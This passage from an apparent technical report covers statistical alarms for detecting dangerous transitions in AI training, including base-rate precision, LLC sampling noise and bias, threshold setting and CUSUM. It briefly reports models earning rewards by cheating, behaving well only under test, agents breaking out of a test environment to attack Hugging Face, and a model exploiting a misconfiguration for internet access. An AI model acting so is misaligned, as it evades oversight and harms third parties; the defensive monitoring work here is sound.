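One response is to calculate precision for a range of base rates. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, recommend plotting precision against the detection rate, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate. They include the detection rate because an alarm that fires only in the most blatant cases can have nearly perfect precision and still miss almost all real problems.

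Likelihood ratios also show which of two alarms is more precise, even when the base rate is unknown. The prior odds are the same for both, so the alarm with the higher ratio always has the higher precision. An alarm with 60% detection and 0.2% false alarms has a ratio of 300, so it is more precise than the alarm in the example at every base rate, although it misses more. *HALLMARK* makes the same point about citation checkers. The comparison doesn't show whether either alarm is precise enough to use.

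Researchers could also examine a sample of transitions and count the dangerous ones. Even if they find none, they can put an upper limit on the base rate. If a share *p* of all transitions is dangerous, the chance of finding none among *n* independent transitions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small. Researchers who find no dangerous cases among *n* can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*.

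*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who may think an operation is safe because they have not yet seen it go wrong. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a certain complication can be confident only that it happens in at most 1% of cases. Likewise, if researchers examined 300 transitions and found them all harmless, a run of 10,000 could still contain anywhere from 0 to 100 dangerous ones, and the alarm in the example could have a precision anywhere from 0 to 48%. To lower the upper limit to 0.03%, they would have to examine 10,000 transitions, as many as in the entire run, and find none dangerous. If they would notice only half of the dangerous transitions, the upper limit would double from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

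The upper limit should not be used as an estimate either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen for caution can have the opposite effect in later calculations. Assuming a base rate of 1% is cautious when judging whether the model is safe, but optimistic when predicting whether alarms will be true. A developer who planned for 48% precision might get 2.6%.

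The same paper notes that standard ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice. Laplace's rule of succession treats every base rate as equally likely beforehand. After *n* harmless transitions and no dangerous ones, it estimates the base rate as 1/(*n* + 2), which is about 0.33% for 300 transitions. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that. The alarm's estimated precision is 23% under the first and 13% under the second. The paper recommends stating what one believes about the rate and why, and carrying the full uncertainty through the calculation.

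The rule of three also requires independent events and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook. Training is unlikely to meet these conditions. Transitions within a run share the same data and network, so 10,000 transitions from one run are much weaker evidence than 10,000 from many different runs.

A constant probability is even less likely, because developers keep changing how they train models. If they saw ten thousand harmless transitions in a model that only predicted text, they would learn little about reinforcement learning, where a model can earn rewards by cheating. The base rate can also change as models become more capable. A model must be able to distinguish tests from ordinary use before it can learn to behave well only during tests, so the base rate for this danger could be zero in small models and substantial in large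 ones. More data from small models would lower the calculated limit but wouldn't make it more relevant to large ones.

### Watching where danger is more likely

If dangerous transitions are concentrated in some parts of training, monitoring only those parts raises the base rate. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 transitions, including 2 of the 3 dangerous ones, happen during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An alarm that is active only in these stages will raise about 10 false alarms and 1.8 true ones, for a precision of 15% instead of 2.6%. However, it will catch an average of 1.8 of the 3 dangerous transitions instead of 2.7, because it can't detect the one outside these stages. Its detection rate is still 90% in the stages it monitors, but only 60% over the whole run.

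Most known cases come from these later stages, where researchers chose to run their experiments. But an alarm restricted to these stages would miss a harmful tendency that a model acquired from its original training text.

Another option is to watch only when the model trains on certain data, such as programming tasks whose tests it could cheat. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests a similar approach to fraud, checking only at high-value decision points, such as before a large transfer. These points are harder to identify in training. A developer who watched only data about deception or violence would have missed emergent misalignment, which arose from training on examples of insecure code.

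Developers could also exclude changes that they have already verified as harmless. Erbacher proposes this for network traffic, where a system might discard packets that belong to a verified session before it looks for attacks. If developers could exclude 9,000 of the 9,997 benign transitions and the alarm still fired on 1% of the rest, precision would rise to 21%. However, a dangerous change might happen at the same time as a familiar one, such as the formation of induction heads, and be excluded with it.

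Gates and Taylor advise researchers to decide which malicious activities they want to detect, work out what would make those activities look unusual, and search specifically for those signs. In training, this would mean building an alarm for a particular danger, such as reward hacking. This improves the likelihood ratio but not the base rate, and it doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought of.

Some other ways of raising the base rate increase the measured precision without making the alarm more reliable in practice. One is to widen the definition of danger, for example by counting scans as attacks. Another is to test the alarm on a collection with an unrealistically high proportion of dangerous cases. Erbacher mentions a test set in which 40% of cases were attacks. At that base rate, the alarm in the running example would have a precision of 98%.

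### When transitions differ in kind

A reasonable objection to all of these calculations is that transitions vary too much for a single base rate to be very informative. The formation of a circuit for commas and a sudden change in how a model responds to rewards are not equally likely to be dangerous, and an investigator who knows which one set off the alarm should take that into account.

This objection is right about individual alarms. In the example with 1,000 late transitions, an alarm has a 15% chance of being true if it fires late, but only a 1% chance if it fires among the other 9,000 transitions, only one of which is dangerous. The overall figure of 2.6% describes neither group well. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends calculating precision separately wherever base rates differ. Doing so does not reduce the total workload, though, because the alarm still fires about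 103 times, and about 100 of those alarms are false.

False-alarm rates can also differ between kinds of transition. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, several detectors fired more often on "hard negatives", the more difficult harmless cases, than on ordinary ones. If 100 of the harmless transitions in the running example closely resemble dangerous ones, and the alarm fires on half of these but only 0.5% of the rest, it still raises about 100 false alarms. If the next run has 500 lookalikes, false alarms rise to almost 300 and precision falls to 0.9%, although the alarm and the number of dangerous transitions are unchanged. A false-alarm rate measured on one mixture of harmless transitions may therefore be badly wrong for another.

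Dividing transitions into kinds makes each base rate more relevant but harder to estimate. If researchers examine 10,000 transitions and find none dangerous, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% for the overall rate. If they divide the same transitions equally into ten kinds, each kind has only 1,000 cases, and its upper limit is 0.3%. The rule gives no limit for a kind of transition that has never occurred before, because there are no cases to count.

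## Noise in sampling-based measurements

The number of noise alarms depends on how accurately engineers can measure the LLC and similar signals. If the measurement errors are as large as the changes they hope to detect, noise alarms will outnumber all others.

### How sampling estimates the LLC

Nobody can calculate the LLC exactly for a language model. Researchers instead move the parameters at random around a checkpoint, favouring settings with a low loss, and measure how much worse the model becomes on average. The estimator of Lau and colleagues is

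LLC estimate = *nβ* × (average loss over the samples − loss at the checkpoint).

Here *n* is the number of examples in the dataset and *β* is the *inverse temperature*, which controls how strongly the sampling favours low losses. A common choice is *β* = 1/ln *n*, which makes *nβ* about 636 for 5,475 examples.

Multiplying a difference in loss by *nβ* turns it into a count of the directions that affect the loss. If moving a distance *u* in one direction raises the loss by ½*μu*², where *μ* is the curvature, the samples follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(*nβμ*) in that direction. They therefore raise the loss by 1/(2*nβ*) on average. Multiplying by *nβ* gives ½, whatever the curvature, while a direction that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing.

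The usual way to draw samples is *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, or SGLD, a noisy form of the gradient descent that trains the model. It starts at the checkpoint and repeats the update

movement = −(*η*/2) × [*nβ* × (slope of the loss) + *γ* × (distance from the checkpoint)] + √*η* × (random noise).

The slope pulls the parameters towards lower loss, and the noise moves them randomly. The *localization strength* *γ* pulls them back to the checkpoint, so that the samples describe its neighbourhood. The *step size* *η* sets how far each update goes. To save computation, SGLD measures the slope on a small random batch of data.

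A *chain* is one sequence of updates. Researchers discard its first steps, called the *burn-in*, because the parameters have not yet spread out from the checkpoint. They record the loss at later steps, called *draws*, and often run several chains with different random numbers.

If the checkpoint's loss is 2.30, the draws average 2.35 and *nβ* is 636, multiplying the difference in loss by *nβ* gives an estimate of about 32. The multiplication also magnifies errors, so a mistake of 0.01 in the checkpoint's loss shifts the estimate by 6.4. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) takes the checkpoint's loss from a single batch at the start of the chain, so running a longer chain does not average out any error in it.

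### Random error

*Random error* is the part of the error that changes when someone repeats the measurement with new random numbers. Suppose 4 chains each produce 200 draws, and the draws, after multiplication by *nβ*, have a standard deviation of 20 units. Neighbouring draws are so similar that each chain's 200 contain only as much information as 5 independent draws, so the 4 chains together provide the equivalent of 20. The standard error of the estimate is then 20/√20, or about 4.5 units.

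An alarm compares readings from two checkpoints, and both readings have errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single reading, or about 6.3 units. With a limit of 10 units, the alarm would fire on about 11% of comparisons in which nothing had changed. A limit of 19 units, about three standard errors, reduces this to about one in 370, which is still too many for a run with thousands of readings.

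Treating all 800 draws as independent would give a standard error of only 1.0 for the difference. A change of 3 units would then look significant, although it is less than half the true standard error.

| Measurement | Standard error of one reading | Standard error of a difference | Three standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 chains of 200 draws | 4.5 | 6.3 | 19 |
| 4 chains of 800 draws | 2.2 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
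| 16 chains of 200 draws | 2.2 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| 4 chains of 200 draws, same random numbers at both checkpoints | 4.5 | 2.8 | 8.5 |

Longer chains and additional chains reduce random error equally well in this example. Each additional chain repeats the burn-in, which takes more computation, but additional chains can show when one has become stuck or wandered off, because its average will differ from the others'.

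The last row assumes that using the same random numbers at both checkpoints gives their errors a correlation of 0.8, so most of the error cancels in the difference. The correlation needs to be measured, because it is probably high for neighbouring checkpoints and lower for distant ones. Sharing random numbers does not make either individual reading more certain, and getting the same result again with the same seeds does not show that a measurement is repeatable.

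*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) adds the standard errors of the two measurements when seeds are reused. This never understates the standard error of the difference, whatever the correlation. In the example, it gives a standard error of 8.9 for the difference and raises the limit to 27.

Each checkpoint's reading is also compared with both the one before it and the one after it. If a reading is too high by chance, the signal appears to rise and then fall, so one error can produce two alarms. A change that lasts for several checkpoints is therefore better evidence of a real change than a single spike.

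### Bias from the sampler's settings

*Bias* is the error that would remain after infinitely many draws and chains with the same settings. A constant bias cancels when one reading is subtracted from another, so it has little effect on an alarm, but a bias that varies with the state of the model can look exactly like a transition.

Localization causes a bias of this kind. For a loss that rises like a parabola, Ji and colleagues' calculation shows that each direction contributes

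½ × *nβμ*/(*nβμ* + *γ*).

With *nβμ* = 100, a direction contributes 0.45 if *γ* is 10, 0.25 if *γ* is 100 and 0.05 if *γ* is 1,000. If *γ* stays at 100 and the curvature doubles, the contribution rises from 0.25 to 0.33, although the data constrain no additional directions. A finite-sample reading therefore depends on both the number of constrained directions and how tightly the data constrain them, so an alarm may fire when only the tightness has changed.

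Ji and colleagues found no range of settings over which the estimate stayed constant for the language model Pythia-1B. They calculated the curvatures directly, which avoids sampling error. Over much of the range they examined, each tenfold increase in the ratio of *nβ* to *γ* multiplied the typical estimate by about four, because a growing number of weakly curved directions contributed to it.

The readings depend on the sampler's settings, so there is no natural absolute value for an alarm limit, and changing the settings mid-run will make the readings jump. Comparisons under fixed settings are more reliable. In a sample of 18 components, halving or doubling the localization radius changed the readings by a factor of about four but hardly changed their order. However, that order compares components at a single checkpoint, and an alarm needs comparisons between checkpoints to be just as stable.

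The burn-in also affects the reading. In one large sweep with very weak localization, Ji and colleagues found that in about 90% of cases the loss was still rising during the 60 draws after burn-in. The chains had not settled, so the reading depended on when they stopped. Averaging only those 60 draws instead of the whole chain increased the typical reading by a factor of 1.9.

### Samplers that fail without warning

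There is no general proof that SGLD samples correctly near the checkpoints of a neural network. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the usual proofs assume a limit on how fast the slope of the loss can grow with distance. They show that this condition fails even for *deep linear networks*, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row. Very steep slopes can make the updates overshoot by more and more until the chain diverges.

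Deep linear networks are useful for testing because mathematicians have worked out their exact LLCs. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters and compared the estimates with the exact values. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which rescales the steps for each parameter, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. It was also better at ranking pairs of networks correctly, which matters more for an alarm than getting the exact value right.

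The two samplers also fail differently. When the step size was too large on a small language model, the preconditioned sampler returned "not a number", while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong value. An obvious failure is much safer for an alarm, provided that the software treats it as a measurement fault. If the software silently skips failed readings, the alarm will not work at the checkpoints that are hardest to measure.

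A sampler's bias can also depend on the kind of point it is measuring. Plain SGLD was accurate at more typical points but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones, where unusually many directions leave the loss unchanged. The preconditioned sampler overestimated the LLC at the typical points. If a model moved from one kind of point to the other during training, the bias would change along with the LLC, and taking more draws would make the misleading difference look more certain without correcting it.

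Exact LLC values are also available for some small nonlinear networks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives them for networks whose hidden units square their input. Each unit with *d* inputs and *p* outputs has *d* + *p* parameters, but one direction is redundant, because doubling the input weights and quartering the output weights leaves the result unchanged. With *K* units, the LLC is *K*(*d* + *p* − 1)/2 in typical cases, as long as the network is not too wide. A network with 4 units, 10 inputs and 5 outputs has 60 parameters and an LLC of 28. An engineer could check whether a sampler returns 28 on such a network, though this would not prove it works on a transformer.

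### Noise from evaluating the loss

The estimator uses the checkpoint's own loss as a reference, which is a poor choice if training has not yet reached a minimum. One alternative multiplies the variance of the losses along the chain by (*nβ*)². This method needs no reference value, because adding a constant to every loss leaves the variance unchanged. At a minimum with a parabolic loss, each constrained direction again contributes ½.

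Researchers measure each loss on a random batch, so differences between batches add to the variance of the losses even if the parameters do not move. With *nβ* = 1,000, batch noise with a standard deviation of only 0.002 adds 4 units to a variance-based reading.

In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) proposes measuring batch noise and subtracting it from the total variance. At each retained step of the chain, the method evaluates the same parameters on several fresh batches. The parameters don't change between these evaluations, so the spread among the results shows how much of the total variance is batch noise. The corrected value is right on average for the path the chain took, even if the chain hasn't converged.

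The correction made a large difference for five small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. At epoch 40, midway through training, batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected signal fell in all five runs, while the corrected signal reached a low point and then rose. If alarms had monitored the uncorrected signal, one for falling values could have fired because the batches had become less noisy, and one for rising values could have missed the later rise in the corrected signal.

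Cai's correction requires several extra loss evaluations per retained step. It applies to the variance method and does not fix a chain that has moved to the wrong place. Cai therefore takes the result to describe one localized path, and to estimate the LLC only under stricter conditions.

### The Pythia-1B study

Ji and colleagues asked whether geometric measurements follow real changes in a language model's mechanisms. They studied Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters whose developers released 154 checkpoints. They divided it into 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 *MLPs*, the blocks that process each token separately. The test task was to predict the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )". The researchers removed and replaced parts of the model to identify 26 components that carry out this task, without using any geometric measurement.

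They then ran SGLD with the default settings of a widely available software library, using two chains for each of five components and the full model at four checkpoints. The chains typically moved the weights by 3 or 7 times the weights' typical size, depending on the step size. None of the 48 chains ended at weights that gave roughly the same predictions as the original model.

Random noise made the parameters drift almost freely, because the pull from the loss was at most about 0.4% as strong as the noise in a typical update. Over 160 steps of size 0.00001, noise alone moves each parameter by about √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04, roughly three times the size of a typical weight.

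The small pull from the loss still trained the model a little on the bracket task. The average loss often fell below the checkpoint's loss, and at least 21 of the 24 readings at each setting were negative, which a true LLC can't be. An automatic rule might still have flagged a move from −172 to −100 as a transition.

Stronger localization did not solve the problem. To keep the weights within 5% of their typical size, *γ* would have to be about 700,000 instead of 100. At that strength the loss no longer influences the chain, so the samples are random points around the checkpoint. The researchers therefore defined a region in which the model's predictions, loss and accuracy barely change, and counted only the samples inside it.

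In the sweep with very weak localization, the sampler moved too far from the trained model. At the final checkpoint, sampling raised the full model's loss from 1.4 to 10.6 nats, close to the 10.8 nats of guessing uniformly among all tokens. Because the perturbed model was nearly useless at most checkpoints, the reading largely depended on how good the unperturbed model was. Over the whole run, the full model's reading had a correlation of about −0.99 with its ordinary loss. An engineer would learn little from an alarm on this reading that the loss curve did not already show.

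The readings for single components were somewhat more informative. They correlated with how well the model represented the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, with a median correlation of 0.46 after controlling for loss, weight size and training step. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the median correlation was only 0.02. A signal can therefore track an ability that develops slowly over a whole run and still be useless to an alarm that compares one checkpoint with the next.

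### Geometry without the sampler

For their main comparison, Ji and colleagues computed the *Fisher trace* of each component from exact derivatives instead of using SGLD. The Fisher trace measures how much the model's predictions change, on average, under small random changes to the component's parameters. They compared it with the component's *causal effect*, how much the predictions change when the component's output is set to zero.

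Changes in the Fisher trace and in the causal effect between neighbouring checkpoints had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, after controlling for loss, weight size and training step. Repeating the measurements on new inputs gave similar results, so this signal was far less noisy than the SGLD readings.

Most of the relationship was a trend shared across the model. When the researchers replaced a component's own causal effect with the median effect of all components, the correlation was still 0.50. When they used the effect of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26. The Fisher trace might therefore help show when the model as a whole is changing, but it is weak evidence about which component is responsible, so an investigator who started with the component that set off the alarm could easily search in the wrong place.

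In a further experiment that explains part of this, Ji and colleagues built hybrids of two checkpoints, taking some layers from the earlier one and the rest from the later one. They attributed 21% of the change in a component's Fisher trace to its own weights and 35% to earlier layers, which alter its input. The remaining 44% came mostly from later layers, which alter how its output is used. Late in training, the rise in the trace came from the input, while a typical component's own weights would have lowered it.

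Other measurements were more specific to a component but also had gaps. An estimate that counts constrained directions followed changes in the causal effect fairly well outside the bracket circuit (0.47) but hardly at all within it (0.09). The researchers attribute the low figure to components of the circuit growing stronger along directions that the data already constrained. An alarm that counts directions could therefore miss a dangerous circuit that has already formed and is becoming more powerful. The *gain Fisher*, which measures how the predictions respond when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down, reached 0.97. This is not very surprising, because scaling an output and removing it are closely related tests.

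Pythia-1B learned the bracket task gradually and reached only about 60% accuracy, so the study does not show whether any of these signals would detect a sudden transition. The study also covers only one model and one artificial task. The correlation between the components' LLC estimates and their causal effects at the final checkpoint was 0.64 on that task but 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text.

### Changes caused by the training recipe

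Developers change the training recipe during a run, for example by lowering the learning rate, increasing the batch size or adding more code to the data. Such a change can shift a reading immediately, before the model has learned anything new.

The learning rate affects the estimate because the standard estimator assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum. Suppose that in one direction with a curvature of 1, training keeps the parameters 0.1 away from the minimum. With *nβ* = 636 and weak localization, the samples have a lower average loss than the checkpoint, and the direction contributes 0.5 − 636 × 0.1²/2, or about −2.7. If a lower learning rate lets the parameters settle to within 0.05 of the minimum, the contribution rises to about −0.3, although the true value is 0.5 in both cases. Across many directions, a scheduled cut in the learning rate could look like the formation of a large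 new structure.

Both Cai and Ji et al. derive how an unsettled checkpoint distorts the estimate, but neither tested this by changing the learning rate. Cai's calculation suggests a way to recognise the problem. A plain slope lowers the standard estimate and raises the variance-based one by the same amount, so the two should move towards each other if training settles. New constrained directions should instead raise both.

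A larger training batch makes the updates less noisy, so it may have a similar effect to a lower learning rate. The size of the batch used for measurement can change the reading even when the model stays the same. If 77.5% of a variance reading is batch noise, as in Cai's networks at epoch 40, doubling the measurement batch would lower the uncorrected reading by about 39%.

Changing the data can have an even larger effect. Ji and colleagues measured the first layer's eight attention heads together at the final checkpoint. With identical weights, the estimate was 3.90 on artificial bracket strings and 0.91 on brackets in ordinary text. If engineers always measure on the current training data, a new mixture will therefore change the estimate immediately. Using the same evaluation data throughout the run prevents this, but a fixed set may contain no examples of what the model learns from the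 new data.

Even the size of the weights can affect these measurements, because researchers have to choose what counts as a small change to a parameter. In Ji and colleagues' measurements, the Fisher trace of the third-layer MLP fell from 2.8 to 0.5 over training when they scaled changes by the final size of the weights, but rose from 0.1 to 0.5 when they scaled by the current size at each checkpoint. A training recipe that makes the weights grow or shrink can therefore produce opposite trends under the two conventions.

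An engineer can't ignore every alarm that coincides with a recipe change, because new data or a new reward may cause a dangerous transition. To distinguish a measurement effect from a real change in the model, the engineer can measure the last checkpoint before the recipe change under both the old and the new measurement conditions. Any difference must come from the measurement, because the weights are the same. If the learning rate changed, the engineer can continue training from that checkpoint for a short time at the old rate and compare the result with the run at the new rate.

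### Checks before a reading may trigger an alarm

Some checks need no additional sampling. Software can reject a reading that is negative, "not a number" or greater than half the number of parameters, which is the largest possible LLC. It can also record how far the samples moved the weights and how much they changed the predictions. Ji and colleagues' limits are a reasonable starting point: the predictions shift by at most 0.02 nats, accuracy changes by at most 2 percentage points, and the weights move by at most half their typical size.

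The chains must also agree. For their more careful sampling, Ji and colleagues ran four chains and required that the variation between them add almost nothing to the variation within each (a statistic called R-hat below 1.01). They also required draws equivalent to at least 400 independent ones. In the example with a spread of 20 units, 400 independent draws would reduce the standard error of a difference to 1.4 and the limit of three standard errors to about 4. Many of their more difficult sampling runs failed these tests, so a developer who adopts them should expect to use more computation or go without some readings.

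If a reading passes, the engineer should repeat both that reading and the earlier one with new random numbers and new batches of data. The change between the two readings should be large compared with the spread of the repeats, which includes errors that the standard error of a single measurement leaves out. Repeating the readings with half and double the step size and localization strength shows whether the direction of the change depends on these settings.

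Engineers can wait to do these repeats until the signal moves, which saves compute, but they should fix the rule for accepting a reading before the run starts. Otherwise they may keep adjusting the sampler until an inconvenient alarm disappears. A reading that fails the rule should count as missing. If several readings in a row are missing, the engineers should run behavioural tests on the latest checkpoint, since the alarm provides no protection in the meantime.

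## Choosing the threshold

An alarm's *threshold* is the limit a signal must cross before someone has to look. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous transitions but also raises more false alarms. The right level depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and on how many readings the engineers take.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

Let *p* be the probability that a transition is dangerous, given the reading. Let *C*_F be the cost of investigating a harmless transition and *C*_M the cost of ignoring a dangerous one, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. A developer who investigates loses (1 − *p*)*C*_F on average, and one who doesn't loses *pC*_M. Investigating is therefore the cheaper choice when *pC*_M is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*_F, which is the same as

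*p* > *C*_F/(*C*_F + *C*_M).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/1,001, so a probability of about 0.1% is enough. The alarm in the running example, with 3 dangerous transitions in 10,000, has a precision of 2.6%. It is worth answering if a miss is more than about 37 times as bad as a false alarm, so an alarm can be useful even when its precision is low. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general form of the rule and gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

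Elkan also warns that people often measure the two costs against different baselines. An investigation takes the same work whether or not the transition is dangerous, so a correct alarm has a cost too. If an investigation has cost *I* and always prevents a loss of *L*, then *C*_F is *I*, *C*_M is *L* − *I*, and the rule becomes *p* > *I*/*L*. If the investigation finds the problem only half the time, the threshold doubles.

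To turn this into a limit on the signal, an engineer needs the likelihood ratio of each reading, not just of the alarm as a whole. By Bayes' rule, investigating pays when

likelihood ratio > (*B*/*D*) × (*C*_F/*C*_M),

where *B* and *D* are again the numbers of benign and dangerous transitions. In the running example *B*/*D* is about 3,300, so with a miss 1,000 times as costly the ratio must exceed 3.3. As Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out, base rates and costs affect the best decision only through their combined ratio. If dangerous transitions turn out to be ten times rarer than expected, the threshold should rise exactly as it would if a miss were ten times cheaper.

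Suppose the signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for benign transitions and 3 for dangerous ones. The table gives the best threshold for the running example at three cost ratios.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best limit | False alarms | Dangerous transitions caught, of 3 | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.7 | 38 | 1.9 | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 286 | 2.6 | 0.9% |
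| 10,000 | 1.1 | 1,284 | 2.9 | 0.2% |

The worse a miss is, the lower the precision of the best alarm. The precision in the table is an average over all alarms, and an alarm triggered by a reading exactly at the limit is much less likely to be true. In the middle row, the probability that such an alarm is true is only 0.1%.

### What the cost rule leaves out

Nobody knows *C*_M for a dangerous transition, even roughly, because it depends on what the model would go on to do and on whether later tests would have caught the problem anyway. When the cost ratio is uncertain, engineers can examine every possible threshold on a *ROC plot*, which shows the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. *Cost Curves* (2006) recommends such plots over single-number summaries, which average over cost ratios that may be irrelevant to the problem. If one alarm is better over the whole range of plausible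 ratios, engineers can choose it without knowing the exact ratio, though the ratio still matters for setting the threshold.

The rule also assumes that someone is always free to investigate. If the staff in the example above can handle only 40 alarms, they have to set the limit at about 2.7, however bad they think a miss would be. This amounts to treating a miss as only 100 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who finds that figure too low should hire more investigators or reduce the work each investigation takes. The formula also assumes that the two-hundredth investigation is as careful as the first, although people respond less well to alarms that are usually wrong.

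Different responses usually need different thresholds. Suppose a miss costs 1,000,000 units, an automated test of the latest checkpoint costs 10, and halting the run costs 50,000. The test is worthwhile when the probability of a real problem is 0.001%, but halting requires almost 5%. A sensible alarm would trigger the test first and halt the run only if the result raised the probability enough.

### How long a halt can last

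OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 give some idea of what the most expensive response involves. In July, the company's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI said that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that a large reinforcement-learning run remained on hold until 28 August. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause that followed lasted 11 days.

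In both cases the company acted on observed behaviour, not on a change in a model's internal structure. In August it also acted on early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The pauses followed real incidents, and engineers used the time to repair weaknesses. A halt after a false alarm might be shorter, because there would be nothing to repair, or longer, because it is hard to prove that an unfamiliar change is harmless.

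Even so, halts of this length are far too long to be the routine response to a structural alarm. If each of the roughly 100 false alarms in the running example stopped training for 11 days, the halts would add up to about three years. But a developer may accept one long delay. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks even though no incident had prompted the delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

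OpenAI's new monitoring system is an example of an escalating response. Detectors that use little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covers. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By the cost rule, someone who pauses an activity while thinking the alert is 95% likely to be false must believe that a miss would do at least 19 times as much harm as the pause.

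That default would be much harder to apply to structural transitions. An investigator can read what an agent did and compare that with what the agent was allowed to do, but 30 minutes would rarely be enough to work out what a new circuit does.

### Looking at thousands of readings

A threshold that is safe for one reading can be far too low for a whole run. Measuring all 144 components of Pythia-1B at all 154 checkpoints would take 22,176 readings. Suppose an alarm fires whenever a reading is more than three standard deviations of the measurement error (three *sigma*) above its expected value. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each reading has a 0.135% chance of exceeding this limit when nothing has changed. Over a whole run without changes, that gives about 30 false alarms.

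The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. To keep the chance of any noise alarm in the run below 5%, the engineer can allow each reading a chance of 5%/22,176, or about 1 in 440,000. For normal errors, this means a limit of about 4.6 sigma. The higher limit also detects fewer real changes. If a real change raises one reading by 4 sigma, the three-sigma limit detects it 84% of the time and the corrected limit only 28%.

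Engineers who can tolerate a few noise alarms may prefer to control the *false-discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged readings that are only noise. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, first calculates each reading's *p-value*, the probability that noise alone would produce a value at least as high. It ranks the readings from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the last position *k* where the p-value is at most *k*/22,176 times the chosen rate. It then flags that reading and every reading before it. With a rate of 10%, the limit for the 40th reading is about 3.6 sigma. Noise alone would push about 4 of the 22,176 readings that high, so if 40 readings exceed that limit, about 4 of them should be noise.

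This method loosens the limit when more readings are changing. But it needs all the readings at once, and a live alarm receives them one checkpoint at a time. If the engineer applies the method separately at each checkpoint, it will raise at least one noise alarm at about 10% of the quiet checkpoints, or up to 15 times in a run. Like the Bonferroni correction, it reduces only noise alarms, not benign ones.

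Correlated readings also change these calculations. If all 144 components share the same random batch at a checkpoint, their errors may rise and fall together. In the extreme case where the errors are identical, the average is still 30 noise alarms per run, but about 81% of runs have none, and the rest have at least one checkpoint where all 144 components raise an alarm. Bonferroni's guarantee still holds, because it doesn't require independence, but its threshold is stricter than necessary. With only 154 separate chances of an error, 3.4 sigma would be enough.

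Heavy tails are more dangerous. An error distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution, as they will be if an SGLD chain occasionally wanders off. Suppose the errors follow Student's *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, which looks much like a normal distribution near the centre. At the same standard deviation, a reading exceeds 4.6 sigma about once in 1,000 times instead of once in 440,000. The corrected alarm, which noise should set off in only one run out of 20, would then go off about 22 times per run.

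An engineer could avoid assuming a distribution by setting the limit from quiet readings collected in earlier runs. This works well for a rate of 1 in 100, but checking a rate of 1 in 440,000 would take several million quiet readings. Most developers would have to extrapolate from fewer.

### Combining readings over time

Extreme limits are necessary partly because the alarm judges each reading alone. A small change that lasts can be easier to recognise over several checkpoints. Factories have long used a method called *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, to detect such changes in their products. If *z* is a reading's distance above its expected value in standard deviations, the engineer updates a running sum *S* after each reading:

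new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + *z* − *k*).

The alarm fires when the sum *S* exceeds a limit *h*. A reading adds to the sum only if it exceeds its expected value by more than the *reference value* *k*. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, readings of 0.8, 1.4, 0.3, 1.9, 1.1 and 1.6 take the sum to 0.3, 1.2, 1.0, 2.4, 3.0 and 4.1, which sets off the alarm. All six readings are well below a three-sigma limit.

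*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommends setting *k* to half the size of the change sought. Among schemes with the same frequency of false alarms, the one with this setting detects that change fastest on average. The usual default of 0.5 is therefore best for a shift of one standard deviation.

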